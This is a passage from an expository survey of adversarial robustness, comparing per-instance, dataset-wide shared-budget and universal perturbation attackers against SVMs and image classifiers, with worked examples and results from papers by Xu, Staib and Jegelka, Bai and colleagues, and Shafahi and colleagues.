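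Moving the plus example at 2 by the same three units raises the total loss only to 5, because the first unit of movement doesn't raise its loss. Moving each of the six examples by half a unit also gives a total of 5. Four of them gain half a unit of loss each, but the two at 2 and −2 are so far beyond the margin that moving them half a unit adds no loss. This even split is also the most damaging attack available to a per-instance attacker with a radius of 0.5.

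The trainer can now choose $w$ and $b$ to suit each adversary. Because the examples are symmetric around zero, any decision boundary stays at zero, and only the weight $w$ changes.

| Allowed changes | Weight the trainer chooses | Summed hinge loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.0 |
| Total of 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Up to 0.5 for each example | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Total of 3 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
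| Up to 3 for each example | 0 | 6.0 |

Each set of changes in the table contains the one above it, so the loss cannot fall from one row to the next. In the last row, the weight is zero, so the classifier gives every example the same answer.

### Separable data

The upper half of the proof makes no use of a misplaced example, so on separable data the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the loss under attack. The lower half can fail. If every example lies beyond the margin, with $y f(x) > 1$, the attacker has to spend part of the budget bringing one back before its loss starts to rise. (A single example with $y f(x) \le 1$ is enough to restore equality, even if the classifier gets it right.)

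For instance, take one plus example at 2, one minus example at −2, and a total budget of 1. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, moving either example by one unit brings it only to the point where its loss would begin to grow, so the worst attack adds no loss. The penalised loss, however, is 1. An SVM trainer prefers $w = 0.5$, which has a penalised loss of 0.5. A trainer minimising the true worst case would have no reason to shrink the weight below 1.

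This gap matters for kernel SVMs, which map the inputs into a space with many more dimensions and draw a flat boundary there. Xu and colleagues point out that some widely used mappings, such as the one for the Gaussian kernel, always make the examples separable, so the penalty is only a bound. The budget also limits changes to the mapped examples, which are harder to interpret than changes to the inputs. Xu and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a small change to an input produces only a small change in its mapped version, so protection against small changes in the larger space also protects against small changes to the inputs.

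### Choosing the budget and the norm

If the penalty represents a total amount of disturbance, a trainer who knows something about the disturbance can set $c$ without trial and error. For example, if the training data come from several sources with known noise levels, the trainer may have a probability distribution for the total. The penalised loss is linear in $c$, so averaging it over that distribution gives an ordinary SVM whose $c$ is the expected total. Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training set into two equal halves and treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, to measure the size and direction of the differences.

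An ordinary norm penalty treats disturbances as equally likely in every direction. In the journal version, Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying background light, which changes every pixel in a picture a great deal but by nearly the same amount. They choose an $N_0$ that allows a large change to the whole picture but only small departures from the picture's average change. The resulting penalty is large for weights that respond to overall brightness and small for the rest, so the classifier keeps most of its ability to use contrast within a picture.

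### Whether separate limits are too pessimistic

Xu and colleagues say that product sets lead to "overly conservative solutions". In the 2008 version, they support this with the smallest product set that contains every attack within a total budget of $c$. Any one example might receive the whole budget, so the product set has to allow a change of $c$ to each. The changes to all $m$ examples can then add up to $mc$, and the penalty on the weights can have a coefficient as large as $mc$. In the table, a total budget of 3 leaves a weight of 0.5, but the smallest product set around it allows a total of 18 and leaves a weight of zero.

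This doesn't conflict with Staib and Jegelka's finding that a shared budget makes the attacker stronger, because they limit the average change, not the total. For non-separable data and any classifier, write $h_i$ for the clean hinge loss of example $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^m h_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_* \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^m h_i + m\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

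The middle expression is the per-instance loss with radius $\varepsilon$. The left expression is the loss under a total budget of $c = \varepsilon$, whose set lies inside the per-instance set. The right expression is the loss under $c = m\varepsilon$, or an average budget of $\varepsilon$, whose set contains the per-instance set. Goodfellow and colleagues consider the outside penalty more pessimistic, which fits the right-hand inequality because adding $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the average loss is the same as adding $m\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the sum.

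Xu and colleagues use the right-hand inequality to prove that SVMs learn well from enough data. They treat the test examples as altered copies of the training examples. As the dataset grows, nearly every test example can be paired with its own training example of the same class within a distance $c$. The summed loss on those test examples is then no higher than under a per-instance attack of radius $c$, which the inequality bounds by the clean training loss plus $mc\|w\|_2$. Dividing by $m$ gives a bound on the average test loss. The proof splits the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it establishes what happens in the limit of large datasets but little about datasets of ordinary size.

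The classifier determines where the per-instance loss falls between the two outer expressions. The attack adds the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the loss of every example with $y f(x) \le 1$, and nothing to the loss of an example with $y f(x) \ge 1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If $k$ examples are in the first group and the rest are in the second, the per-instance attacker does the same damage as one with a total budget of $k\varepsilon$. For the six examples at $w = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $k$ is 4 and the equivalent total budget is 2. As training moves more examples well past the margin, $k$ shrinks and so does the effect of the per-instance attack. Under a total budget, the norm penalty keeps its full size as long as at least one example is on or inside the margin.

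Product sets are therefore more conservative only for some kinds of disturbance. Xu and colleagues consider noise with a known probability distribution and set $c$ just high enough that the total stays below it with, say, 95% probability. They expect a product set to give a much more pessimistic result, which is right if the noise is concentrated. If one of the six examples moves by 3 and the others stay put, but the trainer doesn't know which one will move, a product set needs a radius of 3 and the trained classifier is useless. If every example moves by 0.5, the total is again 3, but a product set needs a radius of only 0.5 and is less pessimistic, with a worst-case loss of 4.7 instead of 5.0. Random noise that affects all examples about equally is closer to this second case, where the total budget overstates the danger.

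### Experiments with product sets

The experimental evidence is mixed. The 2008 version of Xu and colleagues' paper cites a 2007 paper on robust SVMs by Trafalis and Gilbert as observing that, under neutral noise, an ordinary penalised SVM often performs better than one trained against a product set, but it gives no figures. The corresponding passage in the journal version omits this comparison and cites Trafalis and Gilbert, among others, for the milder claim that penalised classifiers tend to be more robust.

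Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Classification* that Trafalis and Gilbert's classifiers keep a separate regularisation term on top of the protection against a product set. They regard this as counting robustness twice, since the regularisation term is itself a form of robustness. Any disadvantage these classifiers show under neutral noise might therefore come from the doubled protection rather than from the product set itself.

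Bertsimas and colleagues drop the extra penalty and keep only the per-instance hinge loss, with a radius chosen by accuracy on held-out data. The radius can be zero, so the method reverts to the plain hinge loss when protection doesn't help. Their uncertainty set differs from the one in Xu and colleagues' theorem, although they describe their formula as equivalent to it. They use a product set, and the norm stays inside each example's loss. On the six examples, a per-instance radius of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.67, a total budget of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and a total budget of 3 gives a weight of 0.5.

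Bertsimas and colleagues tested their methods on 75 datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. They also worked out a simple rule for predicting when robust training helps, which is mostly when the data have many features and the classes are hard to separate. On datasets that satisfy the rule, their robust approach was on average 2.1% more accurate than a penalised SVM and 5.3% more accurate than the hinge loss alone. These figures are for accuracy on new data without a simulated attack, and they cover the whole robust approach, which protects against wrong labels as well as inaccurate inputs. For labels, the approach does use a shared budget, which caps the number of wrong labels in the whole training set.

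The gains over a penalised SVM are modest, but they are evidence against the idea that separate limits for each instance must be too cautious. Xu and colleagues criticise a product set whose radius equals the entire shared budget, and a trainer who tunes the radius on held-out data has no reason to make it that large.

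## Budgets shared across a dataset in neural networks

A linear classifier's output changes at the same rate wherever the input lies. An attacker with a shared budget therefore gains equally from pushing any example that is on or inside the margin, and the budget turns into a simple penalty on the weights. In a neural network, the loss rises faster around some inputs than around others. The attacker does best by using more of the budget where the loss is steep, so anyone simulating the attack during training has to work out how to divide the budget among examples as well as which way to push each one.

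### Wasserstein balls as shared budgets

Staib and Jegelka limit the attacker by the $p$-Wasserstein distance between the original data $P$ and the altered data $Q$:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \left( \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \pi}\left[ d(x, x')^p \right] \right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for moving the data from $P$ to $Q$, $d(x, x')$ is the distance a point travels, and the infimum is over all such plans. The $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P, Q) \le \varepsilon$. The attacker may change inputs but not labels.

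If the attacker moves each of $m$ examples by its own change $\delta_i$, the altered dataset stays in the ball as long as

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \|\delta_i\|^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

With $p = 1$, this limits the average change. With $p = 2$, it limits the root mean square of the changes, so doubling the change to one example uses four times as much of the budget. As $p$ grows, the largest change allowed to any single example shrinks. At $p = \infty$, no example may move by more than $\varepsilon$, which is the per-instance model.

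In the earlier example of three points on a line, A is at 0.6, B at −0.6 and C at 1.6, with $\varepsilon = 1$. An attacker with $p = 1$ can overturn all three. With $p = 2$, the squared changes may add up to 3. Moving either A or B across the boundary uses 0.36 of this and moving C uses 2.56, so the attacker can overturn any two of the points but not all three.

The ball also lets the attacker split an example and move only part of its weight. After overturning A and B, the attacker with $p = 2$ has 2.28 left, enough to move 89% of C. Splitting makes little difference in a large dataset. Staib and Jegelka's Lemma 3.1, which simplifies a result by Gao and Kleywegt, applies if the loss rises by at most $K$ per unit of distance and no example moves further than $D$. The best attack that moves whole examples then comes within $KD/m$ of the best attack in the ball.

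Their Proposition 3.1 compares this attacker with the per-instance one. For any fixed model and any $p \ge 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right] \;\le\; \max_{Q:\, W_p(P, Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q} \left[ L(\theta, x, y) \right],$$

with equality at $p = \infty$. The proof applies the earlier argument for average budgets to $p$-th powers. It also holds when $P$ is the whole population from which the data come, not just a finite dataset.

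The inequality gives a reason to train against a shared budget even if no real attacker has one. If the training set lies within a distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the population, a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ around the training set contains every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the population. A low worst-case loss in that ball therefore guarantees a low loss on new data under per-instance attacks of radius $\varepsilon_2$.

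However, $\varepsilon_1$ may be large. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound on the expected distance that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ examples of $n$ numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so going from one image to 50,000 lowers this factor by less than half a percent. The paper cites later work by Gao that avoids the dependence on $n$, but only under extra assumptions about the loss and the data.

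### A stored budget for each example

To simulate the shared-budget attacker exactly, a trainer would have to alter all the training examples together after every update to the network. Staib and Jegelka avoid this by storing one number for each example, its current budget $\varepsilon_i$. Every budget starts at $\varepsilon$, and each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples and combine their stored budgets into one batch budget, $\left(\sum_i \varepsilon_i^p\right)^{1/p}$.
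2. Search for the changes that raise the batch's loss most without exceeding the batch budget.
3. Replace each stored budget with the size of the change that the example has just received.
4. Update the network's parameters using the altered examples.

For instance, if $p = 2$ and a batch holds two examples with budgets of 0.1 each, the attacker may change one by 0.14 and leave the other alone. The attacker can move budget only between examples in the same batch, but because the batches are random, the budget can spread across the whole dataset over time.

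The fast version of the second part takes a single gradient step, like FGSM. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at example $i$, which is the rate at which the loss rises when the attacker moves that example in the most harmful direction. The best division of the budget gives example $i$ a change whose size is proportional to $g_i^{1/(p-1)}$. With $p = 2$, an example with twice the $g_i$ gets twice the change. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the changes approach the same size, as in FGSM. As $p$ falls towards 1, the example with the largest $g_i$ gets nearly the whole budget.

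### Shared-budget training on MNIST

Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST with $p = 2$ and initial budgets of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They then attacked each network with 15 steps of iterated FGSM, a per-instance attack, at radii up to 0.2.

The network with no adversarial training did worst. The one-step version of their method was competitive with the iterated method in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), and the multi-step version did better. But ordinary FGSM training did about as well as the multi-step version, even though its adversary is weaker in theory, and iterated FGSM training did best.

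The stored budgets behaved as the theory predicts. In runs with $p$ equal to 2, 3, 4 and 7, they clustered more tightly around 0.1 as $p$ rose, and the test error came closer to that of FGSM training.

Staib and Jegelka suggest two possible reasons why the weaker adversary succeeded. Their algorithms may not have reached the optimum, or limiting the loss under the stronger adversary may allow more loss under per-instance attacks. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Training with the one-step version became less stable with smaller batches, in which fewer budgets can adjust at once, and clean accuracy fell.

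The second explanation applies even if the search succeeds. By Proposition 3.1, the shared-budget loss is an upper bound on the per-instance loss, and a network that minimises the upper bound may not minimise the per-instance loss itself. Per-instance training targets the per-instance loss directly. All the test attacks were per-instance, so the experiment couldn't show whether shared-budget training protected against shared-budget attacks.

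### A fixed price for each unit of change

Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a price. The attacker may make any change, but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost, where the cost $c(x', x)$ is usually the squared distance between the altered input and the original. They use a duality result to show that

$$\sup_{Q} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(\theta, x, y)] - \gamma W_c(Q, P) \right\} = \mathbb{E}_{P} \left[ \sup_{x'} \left\{ L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x) \right\} \right],$$

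where $W_c$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan for moving $P$ to $Q$.

On the right-hand side, the maximum is back inside the average, so the problem splits into a separate one for each example. With a fixed penalty weight, unlike with a budget, changing one example doesn't affect what the attacker can do to another. For each example, the attacker only has to compare the extra loss with the penalty. The joint perturbation set is a product set with no limit on size, and the penalty weight replaces the radius.

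For the three points with the 0-1 loss, overturning either A or B raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of $0.36\gamma$, so the attacker benefits whenever $\gamma$ is below about 2.8. Overturning C is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ is below 0.39. The attacker therefore overturns A and B at $\gamma = 1$, and all three points at $\gamma = 0.3$. At exactly $\gamma = 0.39$, the gain and penalty for C are equal, so moving the 89% of C that the budget allowed is as good for the attacker as moving all or none of it.

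In general, the worst-case loss under an average budget of $\rho$ per example equals the minimum over $\gamma$ of $\gamma\rho$ plus the expression on the right above. The minimising $\gamma$ depends on every example and on the current network, so the examples are still linked through $\gamma$. A trainer who fixes $\gamma$ in advance doesn't know which budget it corresponds to, and that budget changes during training. Staib and Jegelka had no formula for choosing $\gamma$ when they tested this method, so they tried nine values and kept the best.

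In return, the search for the worst changes is guaranteed to work under some conditions. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and the cost curves upward at a rate of at least 1. If $\gamma$ is greater than $K$, the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, at the usual rate for neural networks. A small error remains if the searches are inexact. PGD has no such guarantee that its search will find the worst change.

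These conditions are restrictive. A high penalty on changes keeps them small, so the guarantee covers only what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate robustness. The guarantee also requires a smooth network, which excludes the many networks that use ReLU units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, which creates a kink at zero. Finding the worst change for such networks is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

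Staib and Jegelka raise another problem with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Under this norm, the penalty depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so a few gradient steps adjust only a few pixels, whereas the worst attack changes all of them.

### Mean and root-mean-square steepness

Bai, Jiang and colleagues avoid the search for a price by approximating the worst-case loss directly. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the highest average loss in the $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For $p > 1$, and a loss that rises at a bounded rate,

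$$V(\varepsilon) = V(0) + \varepsilon \left( \mathbb{E}\left[ \|\nabla_x L\|_*^q \right] \right)^{1/q} + o(\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. When $p = \infty$, $q$ is 1, so the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ times the mean gradient norm to the loss. When $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the gradient norms.

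Suppose four images have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The per-instance attacker changes each image by 0.1 and raises the average loss by about 0.20, since the mean norm is 2. The shared-budget attacker with $p = 2$ changes the first three images by 0.04 each and the fourth by 0.19. The root mean square of the norms is 2.65, so the average loss rises by about 0.26.

If all four norms were equal, the two attackers would do the same damage. The square of the root mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so to first order the shared budget helps the attacker only to the extent that steepness varies between examples. Training against $p = 2$ should therefore discourage a network from being very steep around a few inputs and flat around the rest, a pattern that Li and Spratling saw develop under per-instance training.

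### The same networks under both attacks

Earlier papers on shared budgets had tested their networks only with per-instance attacks. Bai and colleagues turned their 2023 formula into a shared-budget attack that includes PGD as the case $p = \infty$. With $p = 2$, each step moves an image in proportion to the steepness of the loss at that image. If the root mean square of all the changes exceeds the budget, the attack scales them all down by the same factor.

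The attacker's loss function matters a great deal. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attacker who maximises it wastes budget on images that are already wrong, as happened with the hinge loss in the three-point example. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss that is zero for every misclassified image and, for the others, depends on how far the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's.

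On CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack, which is per-instance. Under the shared-budget attack with $p = 2$, it was 61.3% with cross-entropy and 45.5% with the paper's own loss. The shared-budget adversary is the stronger of the two, but it looked weaker with cross-entropy because its search was poor.

The drop varies considerably between networks. The table compares the TRADES network with networks from Chen and colleagues (2020), Engstrom and colleagues (2019), Gowal and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023).

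| Network | Clean accuracy | Per-instance attack, radius 8 | Shared-budget attack, $p = 2$, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 55.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | 40.1% |
| Chen and colleagues (2020) | 86.0% | 51.6% | 29.7% |
| Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 41.9% |

Wang et al.'s network is 4.6 points ahead of Gowal et al.'s under the per-instance attack but 4.2 points behind under the shared-budget attack. At budgets of 2 and 4, Wang et al.'s network is ahead under both attacks. Of the networks from Chen et al. and Engstrom et al., the one that leads by 2.3 points under the per-instance attack trails by 12.2 points under the shared-budget attack.

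Such reversals are possible because per-instance accuracy depends only on how many margins are smaller than $\varepsilon$, while shared-budget accuracy depends on the sizes of all the margins. For example, suppose two networks each classify ten images correctly, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The first has five margins of 0.2 and five of 1.1, and the second has five of 0.9 and five of 2. Both have a per-instance accuracy of 50%. With a shared budget and $p = 2$, the squared changes may add up to 10. Changing all ten of the first network's answers takes about 6.3, so its accuracy falls to zero. Against the second network, the attacker can change the answers for the five images with small margins and only one of the others, so its accuracy falls to 40%.

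The comparison on real networks is uneven because AutoAttack combines four attacks, while the shared-budget figures come from one kind of gradient search. A better search could lower the figures in the last column and might change the ranking again.

Bai and colleagues also use their formula to estimate accuracy without a full attack. Each correct answer the attacker overturns should raise the average loss by roughly the gap between the typical losses of wrong and right answers, so limiting the rise in loss limits how many answers the attacker can overturn. The calculation took at most 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, whereas AutoAttack took about 3 to 40 minutes. But the estimate is a lower bound only in the limit of very small changes. At a per-instance radius of 8, it exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks, so it can't serve as a certificate there.

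### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained five already robust networks against the new attack, each for up to 20 further passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. They used the TRADES objective but replaced its per-instance attacker with a $p = 2$ attacker. The attacker used the loss that ignores misclassified images. They trained the networks with cross-entropy instead, because the attacker's loss is flat wherever an image is misclassified and so provides no gradient for correcting the error.

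The attacker's best division of the budget depends on how steep the loss is across the whole training set, and this steepness changes with every update. Bai, He and colleagues estimate this steepness from a random 10% of the images before each update. They then give the current batch a budget in proportion to its own root-mean-square steepness and run a 20-step attack within the batch. Unlike Staib and Jegelka, they don't store a budget for each example.

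How closely the batch version matches the full shared-budget attack depends on the network. Against the TRADES network, the full attack lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than a per-instance attack did, and the batch version achieved only about half of that extra drop. Against a network by Cui and colleagues (2023), the two versions were almost equally strong.

The other three networks came from Chen and Lee (2024), Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2023). Chen and Lee's network, like the TRADES one, had been trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images. Gowal and colleagues had added outside photographs, while Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had each used 20 million generated images. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with a budget of 8 for both attacks. The per-instance figures come from 20-step PGD, so they are higher than they would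 be under AutoAttack.

| Starting network | Clean accuracy | Per-instance attack | Shared-budget attack, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui and colleagues (2023) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
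| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

All five networks gained accuracy under the shared budget and lost clean accuracy. The two that had been trained only on CIFAR-10 images gained the most under the shared budget and also improved under the per-instance attack, while the three trained with extra data lost per-instance accuracy. The trade was poor for Gowal and colleagues' network, which gained 1.2 points under the shared budget but lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and about 3 points of per-instance accuracy.

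Bai and colleagues link these losses to the narrower data used in fine-tuning. They suggest training from scratch against both attackers, but leave this for future work because it would need so much computation. They compare each network with itself before fine-tuning, so some of the gains might come from further adversarial training of any kind. Twenty more passes of ordinary TRADES would be a useful control.

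The results also depended on which layers they retrained. Retraining only the last layer worked best for Cui and colleagues' network, but it lowered the TRADES network's shared-budget accuracy at every setting they tried. Retraining every layer of Cui and colleagues' network at the higher of two learning rates reduced its clean accuracy to as low as 57.7%.

### Trade-offs with unlimited data

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) ask whether robustness to an attacker with a shared budget would still reduce accuracy if the trainer had unlimited data and computing power. They study the $p = 2$ attacker in models simple enough to analyse mathematically.

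The clearest case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and its loss is the squared error. If $R(w)$ is the average squared error on clean data, the worst average error in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is exactly

$$\left( \sqrt{R(w)} + \varepsilon \|w\|_2 \right)^2.$$

The worst attack moves each input in proportion to the error the model already makes on it, which enlarges every error by the same factor. Smaller weights make the model more robust, but the true weights are the most accurate on clean data.

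For example, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the true weights have length 1, the noise in $y$ has variance 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The true weights give a clean error of 1 and a worst-case error of 2.25. Shrinking them to 42% of their length lowers the worst-case error to its minimum, 1.87, but raises the clean error to 1.33. More data can't remove this trade-off, because the calculation assumes the trainer knows the distribution perfectly.

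Mehrabi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two-layer networks with random, fixed weights in the first layer. As they widened the network from 250 to 1,000 units, both errors fell but the trade-off didn't shrink. They used a first-order formula like the one in Bai, Jiang and colleagues' paper, so this result applies to small budgets.

In classification, the trade-off can disappear. Mehrabi and colleagues consider two classes that form Gaussian clouds around opposite points, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the midpoint. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the attacker's changes have an $\ell_2$ limit, the best classifier on clean data is also the most robust. The margins have the same spread for every such classifier, and only their average differs. Weights that point along $\mu$ maximize the average margin, which lowers the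 clean error and forces the attacker to make larger changes to cause errors.

Both conditions matter. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, for instance, an attacker can exploit many small weights at once, so the most robust classifier relies on fewer features than the one with the best clean accuracy. The $\ell_2$ result holds even when the budget isn't shared. A per-instance attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ overturns the correct answers whose margins are below $\varepsilon$, and weights along $\mu$ also minimise the number of such answers.

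## One perturbation applied to every input

An attacker with a shared budget can concentrate it on the most vulnerable inputs. An attacker with a universal perturbation has to treat every input alike, by choosing one change $v$ and adding it to all of them. To resist this attacker, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i).$$

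The maximum is now outside the average, so the attacker can't choose the worst change for each example, and a change that raises the loss on one may lower it on another. Mummadi and colleagues describe the examples as competing over the direction of the perturbation, and the attacker has to find the compromise that raises the average loss the most.

### An attacker who cannot see the inputs

Someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens has to prepare it in advance and can't adjust it to each scene. Mummadi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a universal perturbation hid pedestrians from a network that labels street scenes, which might stop an emergency braking system from reacting. A sound played in a room is similar because it mixes with whatever people say. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists audio classifiers and speech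 recognition systems among the targets for which researchers have found universal perturbations.

This adversary model is less realistic when the parts of an input depend on one another. In a loan record, for instance, a fixed change to the monthly payment may contradict the interest rate and the term. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* points out that attacks that ignore such dependencies may cause errors, but the altered inputs are implausible or easy to detect.

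The damage one perturbation can do depends partly on the number of classes. Against a linear classifier with two classes, as in the three-point example, a shift that flips correct "plus" answers makes correct "minus" answers harder to flip. If the classes are equally large and all the clean answers are right, the attacker can therefore cause errors on at most half the inputs. With ten equally large classes, an attacker who pushes every input into the same class makes nine tenths of the answers wrong.

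Ordinary neural networks often fail this way. A universal perturbation reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.2%, close to the 10% it would score by giving every image the same label. Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended ImageNet network put nearly all the perturbed images into one wrong class, even though the attack did not target any particular class.

### The first universal perturbations

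*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) first showed that one barely visible pattern could fool a network on most photographs. The search for this pattern starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding $v$ to an image doesn't change the network's answer, the search finds the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across the decision boundary and adds it to $v$. It then scales or clips $v$ back to the allowed size. The search repeats these passes through the images until $v$ fools the network on a chosen share of them.

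They used 10,000 training images to compute a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 10, and then added it to 50,000 new images. The fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes, ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. It was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six. (A fooling rate isn't quite an error rate. As Shafahi and colleagues note, it also counts images that the network got wrong at first and right after the change.)

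The attacker needs little data and little knowledge of the target. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the decision boundary. For each image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label points toward the nearest part of the boundary. If these directions were unrelated across images, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as a random one with the same effect. A random perturbation needs an $\ell_2$ norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images, but universal perturbations with a norm of 2,000 were enough.

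They collected the directions for many images in a matrix and measured how many independent directions were needed to describe them. For a linear classifier with two classes, one is enough, because the boundary faces the same way everywhere. For CaffeNet, a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation. To test whether these directions made the network vulnerable, they drew a random change of size 2,000 from the 100 most important ones. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. A random change of the same size from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the perturbation from their search fooled it on about 85%. The common directions therefore explain a good part of the vulnerability, but the attacker still gains a lot by choosing carefully among them.

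*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a related idea to neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. One of its attacks computes a gradient for each of many received signals, combines the gradients in a matrix, and calculates a universal direction from that matrix without an iterative search.

The first defence did not work well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to about half the training images and trained for five more passes. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure didn't help. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the network adapted to that fixed set of perturbations, much as networks trained on FGSM images can adapt to FGSM. A better defence would have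 to keep updating the perturbations as the network changes.

### Universal adversarial training

Computing a strong universal perturbation from scratch after every update to the network would be far too slow. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by keeping one perturbation throughout training and improving it a little at each step. For each batch $B$ of images, the trainer:

1. adds the current $v$ to every image in the batch and updates the network's parameters to lower the loss;
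2. averages the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ over the batch;
3. moves every entry of $v$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the average loss, then clips it to the allowed range.

The last two steps amount to

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon \left( v + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\Big( \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_v L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i) \Big) \right).$$

This is an FGSM step with an averaged gradient. A single step is enough because $v$ carries over from one batch to the next, whereas a per-instance attack has to start again for each image. The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training and about a quarter as long as training with seven-step PGD. A faster version computes the gradients for $v$ and for the parameters together, and takes barely longer than ordinary training.

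Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation that changes so gradually could keep up with changes in the network. To test the trained networks, Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations against each one. They capped each image's contribution to the loss so the attacker couldn't raise the average by making the network extremely wrong on one image. They also ran a 20-step PGD attack on each image separately. All the networks in the table are wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the radius is 8.

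| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under a universal perturbation | Under per-instance PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-instance FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-instance PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step. The gradual updates worked well enough, at least on CIFAR-10. The version that needed less compute also had a clean accuracy of 93.5%, but its accuracy under a universal perturbation was lower (86.1%).

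The PGD-trained network lost only about one point of accuracy under a universal perturbation, so it would have made almost all of its errors without the attack. The universally trained network did better under the same attack mainly because its clean accuracy was higher.

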